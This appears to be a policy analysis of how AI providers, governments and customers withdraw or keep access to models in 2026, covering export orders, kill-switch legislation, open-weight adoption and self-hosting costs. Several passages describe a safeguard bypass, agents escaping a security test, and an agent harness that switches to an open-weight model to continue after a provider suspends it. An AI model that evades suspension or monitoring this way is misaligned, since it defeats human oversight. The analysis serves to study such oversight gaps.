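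All of this assumes that customers will have to use the new systems. Anthropic describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as optional for each customer. Its policy implies that an eligible customer who declines them must go back to 30-day storage or an older model once the temporary ZDR ends, but Anthropic has not yet had to enforce this against a large bank. OpenAI has not made clear whether its ZDR customers must accept Private Safety Processing or may keep the older checks on single interactions. If they may keep the older checks, a bank that dislikes EFS can move to OpenAI in January, and Anthropic will face much the same choice it faced in August.

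## What happens when access is withdrawn?

Anthropic retreated on data retention but kept its power to cut customers off. Providers mostly cut off people who break the rules, but the three largest withdrawals of 2026 had other causes, and one of them never took effect. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving two models to foreigners, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off a coding tool that a rival had bought, and the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems.

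| Withdrawal | Who decided | Main reason given | How fast | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for misuse | The provider | The account broke the rules | At the next request | Other providers' models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, March | The customer | Fear that Anthropic might interfere with military use | Up to 180 days | Other companies' models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The US government | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | The same day | Anthropic's other models, and rivals' |
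| OpenAI's models in Cursor, August | OpenAI | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days' notice, then a reversal | Their own OpenAI accounts, and other models in Cursor |

### The export order

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to stop every foreign national from using them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

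On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back the next day, so most users went without it for nearly 19 days. The shutdown also reached the copies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so Anthropic could withdraw its models even where another company held them.

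The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor, but if its tests were sound, anyone who wanted help with these tasks could have got it from another model throughout the 19 days.

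Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

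The order didn't have to stop anyone's agent, because Anthropic's older models stayed online. A customer could switch its harness to Claude Opus 4.8 and continue with a somewhat less capable agent. Moving to another American company offered limited protection, because the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

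### The cutoff that never happened

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between several companies' models. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and withheld its forthcoming model, Astra.

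OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

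OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". The two explanations could both be true. Musk's admission shows that OpenAI's stated reason was more than a pretext, but a company is probably quicker to lose trust in a customer that competes with it.

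When the deadline came on 12 November, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the agreement includes stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI has not published the terms, but it appears to have won concessions by threatening to withdraw access, without having to do so.

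Even a completed cutoff would have stopped few agents. Developers could have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at OpenAI's standard prices. Their agents would have run on the same model and harness, and OpenAI would have had a direct account with each developer instead of one large contract with Cursor.

Customers had little legal protection in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's cloud-switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

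### When the customer does the cutting

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused the day before. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the later court opinion.

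Hegseth then declared on social media that, "effective immediately", no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. The formal steps were slower and narrower. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the government had never done to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and no later than 2 September, 180 days after the order.

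Anthropic sued in two courts. By April, early rulings had left it excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement rule, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

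Advocates of provider control would call it a safeguard, but the Pentagon treated it as a reason to buy from someone else. Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The fear was more about Anthropic changing the model than closing an account, but a provider can do both because it keeps control over what it has sold.

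The 180-day limit also suggests how hard it is to replace a model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its own systems, even though its leaders had wanted it gone immediately.

### Do withdrawals lead customers to keep a spare model?

When a provider suspends an account for misuse, it acts on evidence about that account, and other customers keep their access. Most honest firms don't expect to be suspended and have little reason to prepare for it. They have more reason to prepare for an export order or a feud between two companies, because good behaviour offers no protection against either. The obvious precaution is to have a backup, either a contract with a second provider or an open-weight model, and a harness that switches to it automatically when a request fails.

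This would make revocation partly self-defeating, because a firm that bought a spare model in response to the June order would also have it ready if a provider later suspended its agent for breaking into someone's network.

I think the reasoning is sound, but the evidence that this happened in 2026 is weak. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that government shutdowns could interrupt business, but that is a forecast and doesn't show that anyone bought access to a backup model. Cursor did have a substitute, xAI's Grok 4.5, which it offered on every plan, but it had added that model in July, before OpenAI gave notice. Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model in July shows how useful a substitute can be after a refusal, but the switch was unrelated to the export order.

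However, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter that began just as Fable 5 returned, so customers who added a backup did not, on the whole, stop buying from Anthropic. The Pentagon kept seeking Anthropic's help while officially trying to drop the company. Customers might also respond to the export order by learning more about their own users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If many added them, a provider could obey the next such order while blocking fewer people.

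Better evidence would come from asking the same firms, before and after 12 June, whether they had a second model tested on real work. If the order led firms to add one, those that relied on Fable 5 should be more likely to have done so than those that didn't. Without that comparison, the order's effect would be hard to separate from the effects of ordinary outages and a wish for lower prices, which also lead firms to use several models.

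A firm's choice of backup also affects whether an outside provider can monitor its agent and cut it off. A second closed-weight provider can do both, although it may not know why the first one withdrew access. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines has no outside provider. Firms outside the United States have the strongest reason to prefer an open-weight model, because the June order was aimed at foreigners and a second American provider might receive the same order.

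### Stopping an agent that has a spare

Suppose a firm uses an agent to move customer records to a new system in 100 steps. Its harness sends each request to a closed-weight model and, if the request fails, to an open-weight model on the firm's own server. After step 40, the closed-weight model's provider decides the agent is doing something dangerous and suspends the firm's account.

1. The harness sends the request for step 41 and gets an error.
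2. It sends the same request, including the record of the first 40 steps, to the open-weight model.
3. That model reads the record and chooses the next action.
4. The harness carries out the action with the same tools and passwords as before.

The agent keeps its memory and its access to the database because the harness holds both. It loses any tools that ran on the provider's servers, such as web search. The provider can't see what the agent does after step 40, so it can't tell whether the suspension worked.

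The suspension may still do some good if the spare model is worse. Suppose the closed-weight model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, the open-weight model 98%, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing the last 60 steps then falls from 74% (0.995⁶⁰) to 30% (0.98⁶⁰). But if the agent can restart those 60 steps after a failure, and each attempt is independent, it has an 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts. Failed attempts can also do harm, because a botched move can destroy the records.

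To stop this agent reliably, someone has to act on the harness or on what it can reach. The firm should both shut the harness down and cancel its passwords, since a second copy of the harness could use them and a program the agent has already started may keep running. If the agent is attacking another organisation, that organisation can block it from its own network, as Hugging Face did without knowing whose model it was. The provider may help most by quickly phoning the firm.

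A firm that wants to cooperate can also write a better rule, under which its harness switches to the spare during an outage but stops and alerts a person after a safety refusal or a suspension. The firm keeps nearly all the reliability it wants from a spare without getting around the provider's safeguards. The rule doesn't help if the firm is careless or is itself the attacker.

### What a legal kill switch would reach

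The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large providers to maintain the ability to cut off access and would allow the government to order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

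The bill applies to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an API or a similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

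After such an incident, the department could order anything from a suspended account to a full shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. This process is clearer than the one Anthropic got in June, when it received a letter that gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

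Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the dangers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the bill fits neither case well. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against the two models.

The Hugging Face breach began inside a security test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, so it was not offering that model to anyone.

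The emergency power might not have covered Fable 5, because it begins only once the department finds that an incident has occurred. The bill's definition of an incident includes an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The Amazon researchers had found a bypass, but nobody had reported any harm from it. The revenue test could also miss new models, because Fable 5 earned nothing in the calendar year before its launch. The department could fix that in the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

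The bill would do even less about open-weight models. It might require a large hosting company that earned enough from one to be able to stop it on its own servers, but it would not cover a firm that runs the model only for itself. A shutdown order also could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) ties the bill's urgency to "advanced closed-weight models", for which such an order would work best.

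The bill makes allowance for customers that can't simply stop using a model. The department must consider, among other measures, moving an operation that depends on a model to "a backup system" or an earlier version. A hospital or a power company would need that option. But it would have to set up the backup before any order arrived, and an agent that had gone wrong could continue on the backup unless the customer had set its harness to stop the agent.

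## How much agent work has moved to open-weight models?

Open-weight models are now much more than backups. They processed 11% of the tokens on a gateway used by many software developers in April 2026, and more than 70% by mid-October. Among corporate customers of Databricks, a data and AI company, their share reached 31% in November. Most of the money still goes to closed-weight models, and much open-weight use runs on another company's servers, where someone other than the user can monitor the agent and shut it off.

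### Whose use the figures cover

The most detailed figures come from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. *AI Gateway production index* (Arora and Zhou, 2026) describes a sample of more than 200,000 teams, in which agents account for 59% of the tokens. The table's figures for April and June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), those for July from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and those for August from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

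| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 13% for April, a figure that probably reflects Vercel's revisions to earlier months. In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time.

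Part of this growth came from consumer apps that switched from one cheap model to another. Google processed nearly 40% of the gateway's tokens in April and 11% in July, and most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, especially in personal assistants. But DeepSeek also processed nearly a third of coding tokens in July, so agent work was also moving to open-weight models.

These shares can change quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models in Vercel's data have a half-life of six weeks, so a popular closed-weight release could win back a lot of traffic in a month or two.

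Databricks has different customers from Vercel, ranging from startups to many of the world's largest companies, according to its *State of AI Agents* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 7.3% of these customers' tokens in July and 30.9% in November. The July figure is about a fifth of Vercel's for the same month. The November figure is close to Vercel's for June, so big companies may be moving to open-weight models about five months behind Vercel's customers.

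Open-weight models do better on gateways that cater more to price-conscious customers. OpenRouter, another gateway, attracts developers who want the cheapest useful model from a wide selection, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*. Eight of its ten most-used models in August had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Kong sells gateways that large companies run inside their own networks. Its chief executive told an interviewer that Anthropic was clearly ahead of everyone in Kong's data, according to Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*.

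Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, found that the share of use going to frontier models among its American customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Fortune (2026). Some of that work will have gone to the closed providers' own cheaper models rather than to open-weight models.

In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Surveys like this count users instead of tokens, so they are weak evidence of how much work has moved. A developer who tries DeepSeek one afternoon counts as a user. As an earlier baseline, Meta's open-weight Llama models had 9% of business use in 2025 and DeepSeek had 1%, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in National Law Review's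 *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*.

### What the gateways miss

Companies that buy tokens directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock do not need to send their requests through Vercel, and neither do programmers who run Claude Code or Codex on a monthly subscription. These are some of the main ways people use coding agents, and little of this usage passes through developer gateways.

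A rough calculation shows how much they could be missing. Vercel says its gateway carries "tens of trillions" of tokens a month. Take the top of that range, 100 trillion, and the average price that Ramp's customers paid in September, 68 cents per million:

- spending through the gateway: 100,000,000 × $0.68 = $68 million a month
- Anthropic's third-quarter revenue: about $17 billion, or more than $5.5 billion a month

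All the developers on Vercel's gateway together may spend a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Customers in the two samples pay different prices, but even if Vercel's customers paid five times as much, their total spending would still be small compared with that revenue.

Gateway users are also unusually ready to switch models, since doing so means editing one line of code. For both reasons, Vercel's figures are a poor guide to the whole market and probably overstate the open-weight share. But gateways also miss agents that run on their owners' machines. Those agents use open-weight models almost by definition, so omitting them understates the share.

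Tokens are an imperfect measure of work. A weaker model may need more steps to finish a job, and an agent's input tokens grow much faster than its number of steps. An open-weight model with 31% of the tokens may therefore finish less than 31% of the tasks.

Databricks' figure is probably the best available guide to large companies. If it is roughly right, open-weight models do a substantial minority of those companies' AI work by volume, up from very little a few months earlier. Applying Vercel's 70% to businesses in general would be a mistake.

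### How closed providers lose volume and keep revenue

Vercel's August figures imply a large difference in average price. Closed-weight models took 86% of the spending for 44% of the tokens, and open-weight models took 14% for 56%:

(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8

A closed-weight token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. This ratio ignores discounts, because Vercel values each request at the developer's list price, and it depends on the mix of models people used. It was at least 9.8 in June and about 6 in July, when customers started using two more expensive open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Each costs more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. The gap may narrow, because DeepSeek raised its output price in mid-August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, according to Mozilla.

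A large share of spending doesn't guarantee that revenue has held up. Suppose a firm buys 100 batches of tokens from a closed provider at $7.80 each, then moves 56 of them to an open-weight model at $1:

- before: 100 × $7.80 = $780, all to the closed provider
- after: 44 × $7.80 = $343 to the closed provider and $56 to the host of the open model

The closed provider still gets 86% of the firm's spending, but its revenue from the firm has fallen by more than half. That revenue would return to $780 only if the firm's total use grew about 2.3 times.

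Use has in fact been growing about that fast. In July the gateway's total volume rose by 59% and spending by 37%. Given the shares in the table, closed-weight models processed about 43% more tokens than in June and spending on them rose by about 30%, even though their share of both fell. August is less clear, because closed-weight models would have processed fewer tokens than in July unless total traffic grew by more than 45%.

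Customers also tend to move low-stakes work to open-weight models first. In June, Anthropic collected at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, which Vercel considers high-stakes. Teams that sent more than 10 million requests a month through the gateway divided their work among many models, regularly using 35 on average, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

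Providers can keep some price-conscious customers by offering a cheaper model. Nine in ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and their most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token. Kitson reports that Anthropic still received 64% of the gateway's spending that month. Anthropic could still monitor and withdraw the model these customers had moved to.

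Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can limit what other providers charge without winning much of the market. I think this price pressure threatens closed providers' income more than lost market share does, since a customer who has never used DeepSeek can still cite its price when negotiating with Anthropic.

The volume of work a provider handles matters for oversight, as well as the revenue. A provider that keeps the expensive planning but loses the routine steps, which include deleting files and sending messages, may keep most of its revenue while seeing only a small part of what an agent does.

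### How far behind are open-weight models?

As of September 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The research group Epoch AI estimated about four months from an index that combines many tests. Both figures are well below the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite.

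Mozilla's estimate uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla finds that the horizon of closed-weight models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that their horizon is 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as that of open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours.

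The horizon of open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. I wouldn't rely on that estimate, because a couple of strong closed-weight releases could change both the rates and the starting gap.

A single average also hides a lot of variation:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work through a command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8.
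- On FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering problems, K3 scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6.
- On a test of professional work that experts grade, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.
- When a test asked models to find several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

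The last result matters for long-running agents, which have to keep track of a growing transcript. Developers ran most of these tests on their own models, so small differences don't mean much.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be smallest in hacking, where a small gap is most worrying. Z.ai claims a state-of-the-art result for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, and the model more than tripled its predecessor's score on exploiting software flaws, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Anyone can download the model, and compressed versions run on hardware a small laboratory could afford.

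Mozilla took most of its measurements around the beginning of September. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, Meta has released Muse Wonder, and Anthropic updated Fable in November, all with closed weights. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. Mozilla describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as resetting with each release cycle. The gap was therefore probably wider in early December than in September, and it will probably narrow again as new open-weight models arrive.

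With open-weight models four or five months behind, both sides of the argument about commerce can be right. If a provider releases an agent in January that can break into a well-defended network, the provider can cut it off. That control gives defenders time to fix the flaws the agent can find, but in June someone may be able to run an equally capable agent without asking any provider.

Not everyone could run the June agent, because the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. On the index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. Because of these hardware requirements, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) predicts that misuse of the largest models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, Muse Spark Open runs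 on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so an individual can now obtain the hardware to run a fairly strong model.

### Open weights on someone else's servers

A firm that switches to an open-weight model may not run it itself. Vercel's June and July figures for open-weight use count only the tokens of four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The figures understate open-weight use because they leave out models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. The open-weight traffic they do count was hosted.

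An American firm that switches from Anthropic's API to DeepSeek's is still using a model that an outside company can monitor. But DeepSeek may not look for the same kinds of misuse, and it might not warn a foreign victim as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign.

Two other hosting companies process far more tokens than Vercel's gateway. Together AI says it processes more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it processes more than 40 trillion a day, according to Constellation Research. Their combined volume is about 1,600 trillion a month, at least 16 times the gateway's. Both companies let customers choose and adapt open-weight models without running the hardware themselves.

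The share of all open-weight use that goes through hosts is hard to estimate, because no outside provider can count the tokens when a firm runs a model on its own machines. Constellation Research expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, and Mozilla's survey offers some support for this. Developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge most often, at 27%, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling a model. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. If running their own servers becomes cheaper or easier, firms may move some of their use off hosts, which would then no longer be able to see it.

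A host can withdraw an open-weight model from its service. Mistral, a French AI developer, offered Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its servers in August, then deprecated it on 29 September and told customers to use GLM 5.3 for new work, according to Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). Customers who preferred the old model could run it on another host or download it, options that customers don't have when Anthropic or OpenAI retires a closed-weight model.

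The same freedom makes a host's monitoring easy to escape. A customer who dislikes a host's rules can keep the same model and harness and send requests to another host, whereas escaping Anthropic's rules means giving up Claude and may mean retesting every agent. Because hosts sell nearly identical products, one that reads traffic closely or suspends accounts quickly has little to keep its customers from leaving. I expect competition to weaken monitoring faster among hosts than it has among closed providers, though I don't know of good evidence either way.

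Hosts may also have more to watch for. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. Tse and colleagues point out that extra training can weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless and nobody intends it. If that happens, the host may be the only outside company able to notice.

### Z.ai's licence and staged release

Z.ai has tried to keep some influence over the biggest hosts of GLM-5.3 through a licence that requires a review of very large hosting companies. Z.ai decides how far the review goes. For everyone else, the licence works much like the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software with very few conditions. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is released under the MIT licence itself. noze advises companies to record the review condition in their compliance files now.

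The condition could let Z.ai ask a large cloud company about its safeguards before the company offers the model to millions of people. It could equally protect Z.ai's own sales from a much bigger competitor. It doesn't let Z.ai see any host's traffic or stop a host's servers, and Z.ai would have to enforce it through the courts. Licences also do little to deter people who mean harm, as the reported military use of Meta's models suggests.

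Z.ai's staged release may have done more for safety. First, security partners vetted by Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, it had the same control over the model that Anthropic has over Claude, and it could still have decided to keep the weights private.

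### The dispute over restrictions

In July 2026 more than 270 organisations signed an open letter about open-weight models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to it. The US government was deciding its policy on these models at around the same time. In September Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that the government had recently debated a ban and decided against it.

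One of the better arguments for open weights is that defenders sometimes need a model nobody can withhold from them, as Hugging Face needed one during its investigation in July. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outside researchers examine models directly, let hospitals or governments keep sensitive data on their own premises, and give more countries and companies a say in how people use AI.

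The main argument for restrictions is that publishing a model's weights is permanent. Someone can remove the model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and can have the model write them. One skilled group can then share the altered model with people who couldn't have made it themselves, and the developer can't make anyone install a safer version.

Tse and colleagues accept most of these points, even though Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has a clear interest in publishing weights. They recommend that developers set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that they compare a new model with what people can already get, since publishing one that adds nothing to existing tools adds little risk.

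Their framework is less convincing on agents that escape human control. It omits this risk because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but such evidence would be hard to collect. OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because it had the agents' transcripts on its own systems. If a similar agent ran on a private server, the server's owner might have the only record and might not look at it.

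A US ban on American companies hosting Chinese open-weight models could also backfire by reducing monitoring. Customers who had already downloaded the weights could run them privately, beyond the view of hosting companies, which are among the few outsiders able to monitor them. The ban could still slow the spread of later models, particularly those that need hardware most firms don't own. Whether that would be worth the lost monitoring depends on how many customers would go back to closed-weight models, which nobody has measured.

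Companies' interests in this dispute don't divide neatly between open and closed models. Anthropic loses some sales to open-weight models, while hosting companies, cloud companies and chipmakers earn money when customers run them. OpenAI sells closed-weight models but has also published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Meta released the closed-weight Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open, and according to Patience it makes no money directly from either. A company in that position can gain by giving a model away if that lowers the price its rivals can charge.

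## When does it pay to run a model on one's own machines?

A firm that has chosen an open-weight model can pay a hosting company to run it or run it on its own machines. Running it on its own machines prevents any hosting company from seeing what the firm's agents do. Whether this also saves money depends mostly on how busy the firm keeps its hardware, because a hosting company charges for each token, while a server costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle.

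Let F be the monthly cost of hardware, power and staff, q the number of tokens the server could process in a month at full load, u the share of that capacity the firm uses, and p the price per token of the hosted alternative. A host would charge p × u × q for the same work, so self-hosting is cheaper when:

u > F / (pq)

Suppose a firm's machines cost $30,000 a month to run (F) and can process 60 billion tokens a month at full use (q), and a host charges $1 per million tokens. A full month's tokens would cost $60,000 from the host, so the firm breaks even at 50% use. At 80% use, it saves $18,000 a month. At 25% use, it spends $30,000 on tokens that would have cost $15,000 from the host.

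### The same sum with current prices

GLM-5.3 is a good model to test because it was one of the two strongest that anyone could download in late October. It is GLM-5.2 with additional training, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, so the two need the same hardware.

The price depends on what agents send. In *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, Ayoub, Fama and colleagues analysed 219 real Claude Code sessions. The main agent's median request contained 195,000 input tokens and produced 317 output tokens, and almost all of the input repeated earlier requests. When they replayed similar traffic on their own servers, input made up 98.6% of the tokens.

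So take a million tokens to be 940,000 of repeated input, 46,000 of new input and 14,000 of output. At list prices, with the discount for cached input, they cost:

- GLM-5.2 from Z.ai: 0.94 × $0.26 + 0.046 × $1.40 + 0.014 × $4.40 ≈ $0.37
- Claude Opus 4.8: 0.94 × $0.50 + 0.046 × $5 + 0.014 × $25 = $1.05

This example uses a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* gives a retail rent of $4.25 per GPU-hour and a speed on agent traffic of 34,534 tokens a second per GPU, counting input tokens. Renting eight GPUs for a month (730 hours) costs $24,820. Adding an assumed $10,000 for part of an engineer's time brings the monthly cost, F, to about $34,800. Running at the speed above for the whole month, the server can process about 726 billion tokens, which is q.

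| Set-up | F | q (billions) | Break-even against hosted GLM | Break-even against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s, agent traffic | $34,800 | 726 | 13% | 5% |
| The same, at a quarter of the speed | $34,800 | 182 | 52% | 18% |
| Eight B300s, separate questions | $34,800 | 63 | 32% | 8% |
| 64 older H200s, agent traffic, rent only | $126,600 | 1,150 | 30% | 10% |

The first row is optimistic because SemiAnalysis chose the fastest of 36 configurations, some of which may span several servers. A firm with one server and a part-time engineer could easily fall well short of that speed. The last row uses the speed and rent that Ayoub and colleagues report and includes no staff costs.

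The third row covers 8,000-token questions with 1,000-token answers and no caching, using the speed in SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B300*. Its 63 billion tokens a month are close to the figure in the invented example. But GMI Cloud, which rents out hardware for self-hosting, lists a cheaper host than Z.ai, at $0.74 per million tokens for the similar GLM-5.1. At that price the break-even point rises from 32% to about 75%.

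The comparison with Opus also assumes that GLM uses the same number of tokens per job. If GLM needs twice as many, the 5% becomes 9%, which would still be low.

To reach 13% on agent traffic, a firm has to process about 94 billion tokens a month. The median Claude Code session had 107 turns, or roughly 21 million tokens at the median request size, so the firm would need about 215 sessions every working day. A company with a few hundred programmers could run that many. It might need fewer sessions, because agents also start sub-agents to do part of the work, and these sent more than half of the requests in the data.

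### Why agents fill a server, and why hosts fill it better

Office workers who use a chatbot eight hours a day, twenty days a month, leave a server idle for 78% of the month, even if they keep it at full capacity during those hours. Agents can fill the idle hours by testing software overnight or working through a backlog at the weekend. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on production servers, so more firms have the steady demand that self-hosting requires.

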